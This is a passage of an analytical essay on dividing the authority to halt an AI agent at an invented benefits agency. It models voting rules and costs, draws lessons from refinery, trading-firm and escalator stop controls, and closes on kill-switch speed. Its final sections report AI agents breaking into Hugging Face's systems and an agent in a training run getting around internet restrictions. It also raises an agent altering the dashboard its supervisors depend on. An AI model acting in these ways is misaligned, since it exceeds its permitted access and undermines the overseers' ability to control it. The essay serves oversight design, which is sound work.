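In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) also argue that banks should give each high-risk system a named owner with authority to act, because a committee that shares responsibility tends to stall when speed matters. They cite a survey of 230 American banking professionals in which about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators. Because the figure combines two answers, it doesn't show how many chose kill-switch protocols. Duffus and May also work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to financial institutions. Their argument for naming an individual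 is sound, but that person need not be the most senior one.

One argument against making the administrator the main holder is that stopping the system could take too long. The invented fault costs 720 euros a minute, so two hours spent finding and briefing the chief executive would cost 86,400 euros. The administrator may also have approved the agent and promised savings from it, and so be tempted to ask for another report before deciding. Duffus and May add that an organisation has no kill switch in practice if its managers will not disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it.

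The administrator's judgement matters more as a stop goes on and the backlog grows. The administrator then has to decide whether to bring in more staff, narrow the stop or tell the public to expect delays. There is time to make these decisions properly because the agent is no longer doing harm.

### The oversight body

Outside authorities do stop AI systems. Government and court orders together account for 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's study, more than private decisions do. They can also act fairly quickly when the danger is obvious. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the aircraft within days, before anyone had established the cause.

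An oversight body is most useful when the institution knows about a problem and does not want to stop the AI system. It can also see complaints from many people that the institution has treated as isolated cases.

The oversight body would be far too slow as the main holder of the switch, however. An aircraft type can be grounded between flights, but the invented agent makes 288 additional mistakes an hour. If the oversight body learned of the fault immediately and took only a day to act, almost 7,000 more people would lose their payments in the meantime. It would more likely learn of the fault from complaints, some of which arrive weeks later.

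An oversight body can err by waiting for a complete file, most of which has to come from the institution it is investigating, or by ordering a broad halt without knowing what else depends on the system. It can reduce both risks by asking the institution for its list of possible stops before anything goes wrong.

### The model steward

The model steward, who knows the normal rate of wrongful suspensions, can quickly confirm the fault at the invented agency. The agent makes 200 decisions every ten minutes. If the steward checks 40 of them at random, they should normally find at most one wrongful suspension, but during the fault they would find about ten. If checking a decision takes as long as making one, the agency's staff, who can handle 300 an hour, could check the sample in eight minutes.

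This knowledge also lets the steward choose a narrow halt, such as switching off only the power to suspend. Watching for patterns may sometimes warn of harm before it occurs. Perez cites a study of agents that drifted beyond their limits in small steps. In that study, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps ahead.

But the steward may have chosen the model, adjusted it and defended it in meetings, and can then easily treat a fault as something to repair while the agent keeps running. Familiarity can also make a new problem look like an old one. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A steward who has seen the suspension rate jump after every monthly data update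 might ignore a jump that has a different cause.

Stewards also go home at night. If an agency makes its steward the main holder of the power to stop an agent, it has to pay for an on-call rota or accept that nobody will be authorized to stop the agent overnight.

### The duty operator

The duty operator is already at the screen, so they can stop the agent within a minute or two of noticing a problem. That speed would also help the agency meet its duty to suspend under the EU's AI Act, once the duty applies.

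The objection is that people are poor at this kind of supervision. Perez summarises research showing that overseers tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when a process rarely needs them. He also cites Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they rely on checks people cannot perform. Giving such a person the switch can be a way to blame them for outcomes they had no real control over. Some legal scholars call the human in this position a "liability sponge".

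Operators are therefore most likely to err by doing nothing or by asking someone else first. A junior employee can imagine the reprimand for halting a national benefits service over a false alarm. The harm from waiting is harder to picture because it falls on claimants the operator will never meet. An institution can make operators more likely to stop the agent when they should by writing down the signs that justify a stop and promising not to discipline anyone who makes one in good faith. It should also have operators practise stopping the agent so that their first time is not during an emergency.

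These advantages make the operator a strong candidate to begin a halt. They don't make the operator a good judge of how long it should last or what caused the fault, so the operator is a weak candidate to manage it.

### What refineries do

Refineries have had to divide a similar power. US federal law has long given workers the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but refusing a task does not stop the process. California went further than federal law after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond.

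The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery standard requires employers to let all employees, including those of contractors, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Employees must also be able to recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. That operator must be qualified and have the authority to order the shutdown. The department's proposed amendments, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), leave these powers unchanged.

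The recommendation goes to the person running the unit, not to management. The refinery manager is responsible for compliance with the whole standard, but the rule does not require the operator to get the manager's consent before stopping the unit. A benefits agency could do the same, making the administrator responsible for the arrangement and giving the duty operator the power to stop the system.

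Refinery employers must also document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down. Similar records would help an auditor of the benefits agency, because a log of actual stops alone would not show that call-centre staff asked for one three times on the morning of the fault and that the operator refused each time. Refinery employers must also assess whether their incentive programmes discourage people from reporting hazards. At the agency, a bonus for clearing claims quickly might have that effect.

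The right to recommend a stop is of little use if the operator doesn't respond. On the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train at Holland Park station pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing little or no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Agency staff who recommend a stop and hear nothing may likewise start unplugging equipment themselves, or they may assume the operator has dealt with the problem. The operator should acknowledge every recommendation and record the decision.

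The comparison with refineries has limits. A qualified refinery operator is a trained specialist, while the agency's duty operator may be a caseworker who took a short course, so the agency would have to train its operators before giving them the same power. But an abrupt refinery shutdown can itself release toxic gas, whereas pausing the agent's power to suspend payments puts nobody in immediate danger, so the agency can allow more people to do it.

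### What trading firms do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order. The kill function does not cover completed trades, just as a stop at the benefits agency would not cover letters already sent.

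The regulation requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at all times either direct access to the kill function or contact with the people who have that access. A firm may therefore leave the switch with its traders, provided that compliance staff can always reach whoever holds it. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has a parallel provision for trading venues in its handbook, with the same two options.

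Other rules keep that contact from becoming a formality. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. The trader in charge and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. The firm must also periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, to ensure that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

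The benefits agency could copy the practice of having a second watcher fairly cheaply. If the model steward monitors the agent, someone outside the steward's team should see the same figures and be free to challenge the steward's reading of them. This would guard against the kind of mistake the staff at La Porte made.

The regulation also provides for automatic stops. After a preset number of repeated executions of a trading strategy, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Alerts must reach the monitoring staff within five seconds of the event. The agency could similarly set its software to pause all suspensions when their rate passes a limit. An automatic pause helps most at night, when the operator may be alone and tired, but it catches only the faults that somebody thought to measure.

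California lets every refinery worker ask for a shutdown, while the trading rules require firms to limit the number of people with critical access to their systems and to keep that access traceable. The trading rules also require a policy on using the kill function but let each firm decide who may use it. An institution can combine the two approaches by letting anyone recommend a halt, giving the controls to a short list of people, and logging each use under the name of the person responsible. Both sets of rules show what regulators consider workable, but a record of how often people used these powers, and whether they were right to, would be stronger evidence.

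### The invented agency's authority table

No single role works well as the only holder of the power to stop, so the agency divides it according to how much damage a mistaken stop would do. The duty operator, the model steward and the security officer may each order a halt if the agency controls it, technicians at the agency can reverse it within minutes, and it leaves the fallback running. Each can act even if the other two disagree, so one person's hesitation cannot keep the agent running.

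This includes removing all the agent's access to tools and records, because the first hour of a false stop costs the invented agency only about as much as six minutes of the fault.

Only the security officer or the administrator may order a halt that might disable the fallback or affect other services. They must first ask a colleague for a view and wait no more than five minutes for it, but the colleague cannot veto the halt. Only the administrator may take the agent out of service for more than a day, but a shorter halt does not expire just because the administrator has not yet decided.

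The agent runs all night, so every daytime role has a deputy with the same powers. A duty director stands in for the administrator, and on-call staff stand in for the security officer and the steward. The night operator may order a halt without waking anyone first.

| Kind of stop | Who may order it alone | Whom they must consult | Whom they tell | Who deputises at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of claims the agent decides per hour | Duty operator or model steward | Nobody | The other of the two at once; administrator the next working day | Night operator or on-call steward |
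| Removal of the agent's power to suspend payments | Duty operator, model steward or security officer | Nobody | The other two at once; administrator within an hour | Night operator, or on-call technician if the operator is unavailable |
| Removal of all the agent's access to tools and records | Duty operator, model steward or security officer | Nobody | The other two and the fallback team at once; administrator within an hour | Night operator, or on-call technician if the operator is unavailable |
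| Shutdown of servers and connections that staff also use | Security officer or administrator | Technician responsible for the fallback | Duty operator, model steward and all affected teams | On-call security officer |
| Request that the supplier stop the model | Security officer or administrator | Model steward | Duty operator and fallback team | On-call security officer |
| Withdrawal of the agent from service for more than a day | Administrator | Security officer and model steward | Oversight body, minister's office and affected claimants | Duty director, though the decision can usually wait until morning |
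| Halt imposed from outside | Oversight body, within its legal powers | Whomever the law requires | Administrator, who instructs the duty operator | Duty director receives the order |

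## Deciding how many people must agree

At the invented agency, the duty operator, the model steward and the security officer may each stop the agent alone. An administrator might object that this lets one nervous employee halt a national service, and ask that a second or third person agree first. Each additional required approval prevents some false stops but causes some necessary stops to be missed. The agency can roughly estimate how many of each to expect with a short calculation.

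### Three rules for three people

Suppose a suspicious signal arrives, such as a run of complaints or a jump in the suspension rate. Each of the three holders of stop authority decides whether they would stop the agent. Each recognises a real fault with probability d, and raises a false alarm with probability f when nothing is seriously wrong. Assume for now that they judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

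If any one of them may stop the agent, a real fault gets through only when all three miss it, so they stop it with probability 1 − (1 − d)³. If all three must agree, they stop it with probability d³. If two of the three must agree, they stop it when all three recognise it or when exactly two do. There are three possible pairs, and each has probability d²(1 − d) of recognising the fault while the third person misses it, so the total is 3d²(1 − d) + d³. Replacing d with f in these formulas gives the chance of a false stop under each rule.

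The table uses invented values of d = 0.7 and f = 0.02.

| Rule | Formula | Real faults stopped | Harmless signals that lead to a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 1 − (1 − d)³ | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 3d²(1 − d) + d³ | 78.4% | 0.12% |
| All three must agree | d³ | 34.3% | 0.0008% |

A sole holder with the same abilities would stop the system for 70% of real faults and 2% of harmless signals. Two-of-three voting catches more real faults and causes fewer false stops, which helps explain its appeal. Letting any one of the three stop the system catches most of the faults that voting misses, but it produces about fifty times as many false stops as voting does.

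### What each rule costs the agency

The best rule depends on how much a missed fault and a false stop each cost, and on how often a signal is real. At the invented agency, 5% of suspicious signals come from real faults. A missed fault runs for four more hours at 43,200 euros an hour, for a total of 172,800 euros. A false stop lasts an hour and a half. At the backlog rates given earlier, it costs 4,500 euros for the first hour and another 4,500 for the next half-hour, for a total of 9,000 euros.

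Under the any-one rule, missed faults then cost an average of about 233 euros per signal (0.05 × 0.027 × 172,800 euros). False stops add about 503 euros (0.95 × 0.0588 × 9,000 euros).

| Rule | Missed faults, euros per signal | False stops, euros per signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 233 | 503 | 736 |
| Two of three must agree | 1,866 | 10 | 1,876 |
| All three must agree | 5,676 | Less than 1 | 5,677 |

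The sums leave out the cost of the stoppage that follows a correct halt. Including it would narrow the gap between the first two rules by only about 85 euros.

The any-one rule is the best choice even though slightly more than half of the stops it produces are false. When one holder sees a fault and the other two don't, about 15% of the alarms are real. Ignoring such an alarm costs about 25,400 euros on average, while acting on it costs about 7,700. A manager who read only the log of stops wouldn't see this difference, and might conclude that staff were overreacting and take the power away from them.

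Two-of-three voting becomes the cheapest rule once a false stop costs more than about 30,000 euros. The cost of the agency's backlog reaches that figure after a little over three hours, so an agency that is slow to restart has more reason to require a second person's agreement before stopping the system. Requiring all three to agree becomes the cheapest rule only when a false stop costs more than about 3.4 million euros.

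The better rule also depends on the share of signals that indicate a real fault. At the original costs, voting is better than the any-one rule if that share is below about one in 64. An agency can't estimate the share unless it also records false alarms.

### How many people should hold the switch

The general version of this calculation comes from economics. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models an organisation whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, and at least k must approve, the organisation accepts it with probability equal to the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Treating a halt as the project gives the agency's three formulas.

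Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if one member's approval is enough, and a hierarchy if a proposal must pass every level in turn. A committee votes all at once and needs k approvals. A procedure that sends the duty operator to the steward for approval, and then to the duty director, is a hierarchy, and it catches only as many faults as a unanimous committee. They point out that a hierarchy is likely to be the slowest of the three, because each level waits for the one below.

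In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. That judgement concerned economic projects, so an agency's own costs are a better guide. Two of the 1988 results apply more directly. An organisation should require more agreement when the average proposal is worse, just as the agency should when real faults are rarer. A larger committee should also require more votes, but the number required should grow more slowly than the membership.

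The second result matters to an agency that wants to add holders. If five people as able as the original three held the switch, the any-one rule would produce false stops on 9.6% of harmless signals and cost about 843 euros per signal. Requiring two of the five to agree would stop 96.9% of real faults and cost about 299 euros per signal. If the agency gave the switch to fifty caseworkers, each with the same 2% false-alarm rate, at least one of them would stop the agent on 64% of harmless signals. This supports the earlier suggestion that anyone may recommend a halt but only a few people may order one.

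*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same danger more generally. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for everybody. With enough people, honest errors can cause this even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should act, but in a group of four there is about a 50% chance that somebody will.

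The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If all three holders must agree to a halt, each can likewise veto it, so the most complacent of them decides whether it happens.

They propose that people in this position become less likely to act, or to veto, on their own judgement alone. One way to do this is for each person to imagine that their own vote is decisive. A person who can act alone should demand stronger evidence, because acting changes the outcome only if nobody else thinks it worthwhile. A person with a veto should be readier to agree, because refusing changes the outcome only if everyone else has said yes.

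Training duty operators to hold back in this way would be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can reverse the action, as they can with a pause. They also accept that an existing bias against acting alone may already offset the curse, in which case more conformity would make matters worse. In Perez's incident study, discussed earlier, a stop was available but not used in 340 cases, which suggests that hesitation is the more common problem. However, his database would tend to miss false stops, because a needless pause rarely causes reportable harm.

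Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often manage the curse without individuals having to correct for it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Likewise, an operator can reasonably act on a suspicion if somebody competent will review the halt soon afterwards. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has built no such safeguards. An agency is closer to that situation if it has nobody to review halts at night.

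### Officials differ in what they notice and what they want

Sah and Stiglitz assume that every member is equally able, but the agency's three holders are not, because they watch for different things. Suppose the steward has a 90% chance of recognising a fault in the benefit rules, the operator 70%, and the security officer, who watches for intruders, only 10%. The any-one rule still stops 97.3% of such faults, while two-of-three voting stops 66.4% and the all-must-agree rule only 6.3%. If the fault were an attack, the security officer would see it, but the other two might miss it.

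Specialists are therefore better suited to watching for faults independently than to voting together. If an agency wants a vote, it should choose people who can all judge the kind of fault in question, or count "no" votes only from those who have looked at relevant evidence.

The model also assumes that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Under that assumption, Sah and Stiglitz show that members do best to vote according to their own judgement, whatever the others do, provided that each is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. The agency's figures meet this condition. But an administrator who is responsible for the backlog may vote against a halt they think is justified. That vote does little harm if any one member can order the halt, because the other two can still act, but it blocks the halt if all three must agree.

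### Three votes that are really one

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose all three holders rely on the same dashboard, and one real fault in five doesn't show up on it, so nobody recognises those faults. If each holder recognises 87.5% of the visible faults, each person's overall rate is still 70%.

The any-one rule now stops only 79.8% of real faults, down from 97.3%, while two-of-three voting stops 76.6%, almost as many as before. If false alarms remain independent, voting becomes slightly cheaper, at about 2,035 euros per signal against 2,244 for the any-one rule. If the dashboard also causes half of each person's false alarms by misleading everyone at once, the any-one rule is again cheaper, but only slightly, at roughly 2,080 euros against 2,110. In both cases, the agency loses far more by relying on one dashboard than by choosing the more expensive rule.

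Deference has the same effect. If the operator and the steward always wait for the security officer's view and then agree, the agency is relying on one person's judgement. Every rule then stops 70% of real faults and 2% of harmless signals, at a cost of 2,763 euros per signal. The three signatures still make the decision look better supported than it is. An auditor should therefore ask how often the holders have disagreed, because a long record of unanimous votes may mean only that two of them copied the third.

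Industrial plants have dealt with a similar problem in their automatic shutdown systems. As Perez explains, these systems consist of sensors, control logic and valves that bring a process plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers often install three sensors and shut the plant down when any two read past the limit, so a single broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. This arrangement suits plants where an abrupt stop can itself release pressure or toxic gas, because the harm from a false stop, as counted in the earlier calculation, is high there.

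Voting between sensors protects against separate failures but not against one cause that affects them all. In 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered the malware, later named Triton, only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Three working sensors are no help if an attacker controls the equipment that counts their votes. An AI agent would create a similar weakness if it could alter the dashboard or message channel its supervisors depend on.

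Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares organisations with machines built from unreliable parts. Engineers have proved that imperfect components can form a perfectly reliable system, but Sah considers the result of little practical use to organisations because it requires an infinite number of components, and hence an infinite cost. Officials are also harder to keep independent than sensors, because they have superiors and reputations and talk to one another.

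An agency can still make the holders less likely to all make the same mistake. The operator can watch individual decisions and complaints, the steward can check a random sample of files, and the security officer can read access logs that the agent cannot change. If a decision needs several votes, each person can write down a view before hearing the others, with the most junior going first. They should then discuss the evidence, because pooling what they know can produce a better answer than counting votes. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information when there is time, but warn that it can be slow and that people often still disagree afterward.

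The agency also has to decide how to count a missing vote. Industrial plants commonly design their shutdown systems so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state. Suppose the agency uses two-of-three voting and cannot reach one of the holders. If the missing vote counts as a "no", both of the others must agree, and they stop only 49% of real faults. If it counts as a "yes", either of them can stop the agent, and they catch 91% of real faults, with false stops on about 4% of harmless signals. When the agency can easily reverse a stop, counting a missing vote as a "yes" is much better.

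### Permission that nobody uses

So far the calculation has assumed that people who recognise a fault act on it. The escalator death described earlier, in Somerville, near Boston, in February 2026, shows how badly that assumption can fail even under the most permissive rule possible. Anyone could have pressed the button, the transit authority (MBTA) said in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about twelve people walked past the trapped man, and the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes. Two riders were willing to help and, according to Perez, pulled at him briefly before moving on, but they didn't use the button.

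If each of the twelve had had an independent 30% chance of pressing it, somebody would almost certainly have done so (a probability of 98.6%). Either each person's chance was far lower or people were influenced by one another, and the footage doesn't show which. Bystanders often do act. Perez cites research on public conflicts in several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases.

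After the death, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that it was the rider just ahead and that the victim injured a hand. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge had also pressed a stop button in June and that the trapped person was unhurt.

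These rescues are consistent with a successful campaign but don't prove that it worked. Riders may have learned the same lesson from news of the death. Someone standing just ahead of a falling person is also better placed to act than someone on the staircase alongside, where riders had passed the man in February. The rule about who could press the button stayed the same throughout.

Publicizing a stop control also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. This reduced false stops but made it more likely that people would fail to stop an escalator in an emergency. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

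Giving someone the job of watching may help more than telling everyone they are allowed to act. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), from Washington's rail safety regulator (WMSC), describes a passenger who lost control of a pushcart and fell. The station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds later. One case proves little, but a manager on duty cannot assume that responding is someone else's job.

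Duty and training are not enough either. Airline pilots have both, yet they abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, a figure Perez takes from a 2017 report by the Flight Safety Foundation. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. These pilots are close to completing a familiar task, so the figure is not an estimate of how an agency's staff would behave. It does show that people in a profession that takes safety seriously can fail to follow a clear instruction to stop.

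Hesitation does the most damage when several people must agree. Suppose the agency's three holders each recognise 70% of real faults but act on only half of those, which lowers d to 0.35. The any-one rule then stops 72.5% of real faults, two-of-three voting stops 28.2%, and the all-must-agree rule stops 4.3%. If d fell to the pilots' rate of 3%, two-of-three voting would stop fewer than three real faults in a thousand. An agency should therefore use drills to measure how often its staff press the switch, and use that figure for d instead of their score on a recognition test.

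### Matching the number of people to the danger of the stop

The agency's own figures support a graded rule. They also support the authority table's provision that one person may order any of the three mildest stops, which the agency can undo within minutes. A second holder who disagrees should not be able to cancel the halt by switching the agent back on, because the two could then repeatedly reverse each other's decisions, starting and stopping claimants' payments.

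The choice is less clear-cut when a shutdown also disables the fallback. All 1,200 claims an hour would then wait, and a mistaken shutdown would pass the 30,000-euro mark after a little over two and a half hours. The authority table requires the security officer or administrator to consult a colleague first but gives the colleague no veto. This is a reasonable compromise if the agency can restore the servers within that time.

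More people should have to agree when a stop could do serious harm. For example, halting the agency's shared systems halfway through the monthly payment run might leave many thousands of people unpaid. If the agency put the cost of a mistaken halt at 500,000 euros, two-of-three voting would be by far the cheapest rule. The agency should pick voters who understand the payment run, and set a time limit after which the halt can go ahead without the votes of those who haven't responded.

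Requiring all three to agree is hard to defend even for very dangerous stops. The cost would justify it only above 3.4 million euros, and it would still let about two-thirds of real faults continue. An agency facing such a stop would do better to redesign the system so that a smaller stop is enough.

One skilled person can also take the place of a vote. A refinery shutdown is more dangerous than anything the benefits agency could order, yet California's rules let one qualified operator order it. The operator follows a prepared shutdown sequence and so only has to decide whether to start it. At the agency, a trained person who recognised 90% of real faults and raised a false alarm on one harmless signal in a thousand would do better on both measures than two-of-three voting among the present holders.

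The agency can often combine speed and agreement by stopping the agent in two steps. One person first orders the narrow halt, and the holders then decide together whether to go further. If removing the power to suspend ends 90% of the harm, a mistaken refusal to go further costs a tenth as much as before. Two-of-three voting then becomes the better rule for the second step once a false stop would cost more than about 3,000 euros. If an attack is suspected, the security officer should cut off all the agent's access at once, alone, and consult the others afterwards, because an intruder could use the delay to read claimants' files.

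## Notifying security officers without delaying the stop

The security officer is best placed to recognise an attack, so somebody has to tell them when the duty operator or the model steward stops the agent. The agency has to decide when that happens. The operator could wait for the officer's approval before stopping the agent, alert the officer while stopping it, or report the halt afterwards within a set time.

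Suppose the duty operator at the invented benefits agency sees a run of odd payment suspensions at 9:20. Under a prior approval rule, the agent continues the suspensions until the officer answers, which could take five minutes, or half a day if the officer is on a plane. Under a simultaneous alert rule, the control that pauses the agent also messages the officer, who can start looking for an intruder while the agent is idle. Under a later notice rule, the operator stops the agent and then has, say, an hour to report it. With either of the last two rules, the officer can order a broader halt but can't prevent the first one.

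### What early notice protects

An operator may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault and remove only the power to suspend, which would leave the intruder able to read claimants' files. If the security officer hears about the halt quickly, somebody will check for an intruder sooner.

Early notice also protects the evidence. Restarting a server clears its working memory, installing a repaired version of the agent may overwrite the faulty one, and routine clean-up programs delete old logs. A security officer who knows about the halt can have the memory, the faulty version and the logs copied first. The officer can also check whether other software uses the same credentials or whether another department's agent has begun to misbehave.

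The other concern is that a stop may warn an intruder. Someone who suddenly loses access knows that the agency has noticed, and may delete traces or switch to a second, undiscovered account. A security officer may therefore want to watch an intruder for a while before shutting anything off. Only this concern supports asking the security officer before a stop. For the others, an alert sent at the moment of the stop informs the officer quickly enough.

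Even the risk of warning an intruder is a weak reason to let the security officer veto a stop at a benefits agency, because claimants lose their payments while the officer watches the intruder. The agency can usually avoid this conflict by removing only the AI's power to suspend payments. This leaves the servers running and their memory intact, and an intruder might mistake it for a routine change. An officer who is already tracking an intruder could tell operators which kind of halt to use for the next few days, while leaving them free to use it.

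Security teams themselves often act before they know what caused an incident. Perez recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### What a wait costs the invented agency

Each minute, the fault at the invented agency causes another 4.8 wrongful suspensions, which together cost 720 euros to correct. If the fault is real and the operator waits 30 minutes for approval, the wait costs 21,600 euros. If the operator stops the system at once and restarts it 30 minutes later because the officer finds nothing wrong, the delayed claims cost 2,250 euros. Stopping first is therefore better when the chance of a real fault exceeds 2,250 ÷ 21,600, or about 10%.

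A suspicious signal alone does not reach that level, since only 5% of such signals at the agency come from real faults. An operator who hears of one odd complaint should check a few files before stopping anything. If one of the three holders of stop authority has looked and concluded that the fault is real, the chance that it is real rises to about 65%, given the detection and false-alarm rates in the previous section. Waiting half an hour then costs about 14,000 euros on average, more than six times as much as stopping. If the other two holders have also looked and disagree, the chance is about 15%, and stopping first is still slightly cheaper than waiting.

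During the first hour, the 10% figure does not depend on the length of the wait, because the fault costs a constant 720 euros a minute and the stoppage a constant 75. Over two hours, the growing backlog raises the figure to about 16%.

The wait matters when the agency can't quickly undo a needless stop. Let F be the cost of a needless stop in euros, w the wait in minutes, and p the chance of a real fault. Waiting loses 720w euros if the fault is real. Stopping first loses F euros only if the fault isn't real, because a real fault would force a stop anyway. Stopping first is therefore better when p is greater than F ÷ (F + 720w). The table gives this threshold for four kinds of stop and three waits.

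| Cost of a needless stop | Officer answers in 5 minutes | In 30 minutes | In 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 euros (the agency restarts after ten minutes) | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 9,000 euros (the stop lasts an hour and a half) | 71% | 29% | 9% |
| 30,000 euros (the fallback is also down, for over two and a half hours) | 89% | 58% | 26% |
| 500,000 euros (the stop interrupts the monthly payment run) | 99% | 96% | 85% |

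A holder who is 65% sure should stop the system without waiting for approval wherever the threshold is below 65%. If the agency can undo the stop in ten minutes, the threshold is below 65% for every waiting time considered. For the payment run, it is not below 65% for any of them, so prior approval is justified even if it takes two hours.

The middle rows depend on how fast the officer answers. If a needless stop lasts an hour and a half, asking first is worthwhile only if the officer answers within about seven minutes. If the fallback goes down too, the limit is about 23 minutes. The authority table's five-minute consultation for broad shutdowns is well within that limit. An agency that wants prior approval for anything narrower should first run drills at different hours, including at night, and time the replies.

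All these figures make prior approval look better than it is, because they assume that the officer always gives the right answer. In the previous section's example, the security officer had only a 10% chance of recognising a fault in the benefit rules. An officer who looks for an intruder, finds none and tells the operator to carry on has not checked for such a fault. If the officer turned down nine halts in ten and each missed fault ran for another four hours, the average loss per real fault would be about 155,500 euros, on top of the cost of the wait. The officer can better judge whether a particular halt would destroy evidence than whether the agent is deciding claims correctly.

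Software can alert the security officer when the operator presses the control, at almost no cost and without delaying the stop. If the fault turns out to be an attack, telling the officer an hour later gives the intruder an extra hour in any system the stop didn't reach. Later notice suits only minor measures, such as a cap on hourly decisions. An officer who gets urgent messages about every small adjustment may stop reading them.

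### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had warning messages of this kind. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the American markets regulator's case against the firm, describes the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new trading software on its servers over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old, defective function that the new type of order would activate.

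From about 8:01, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the order-routing system and described an error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server repeatedly sent new orders to the market for 212 small customer orders, without recording that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the fault.

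Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

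According to the SEC, the firm had no procedures for responding to such an incident, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The Knight case shows what can happen when an organisation tries to diagnose a fast-moving fault before stopping it. A rule requiring a security officer's prior approval builds in the same delay, since an officer can't responsibly approve or refuse a halt without some diagnosis. The case isn't direct evidence against such a rule, because nobody at Knight was waiting for an officer's approval. The emails also show that sending a notice is not enough. At the benefits agency, the alert about a halt should go through a channel that doesn't also carry routine errors, to a named person on call who has to acknowledge it.

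### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

A fast kill switch shortens only the time between the decision to intervene and the halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job receives an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system requests a halt, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its later requests. To handle the volume of requests, the software stores recent permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

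The 35 seconds start with the instruction to stop. They don't include the time spent noticing a problem or deciding what to do about it, and an incident two months earlier shows how long that can be. On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Staff stopped the run by hand roughly two and a half hours after that.

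Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a run that should have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. At the benefits agency's rates, 35 seconds of the fault would cost 420 euros and two and a half hours would cost 108,000 euros. A written instruction telling the operator to stop the agent whenever an automatic stop fails would help the agency far more than a faster switch.

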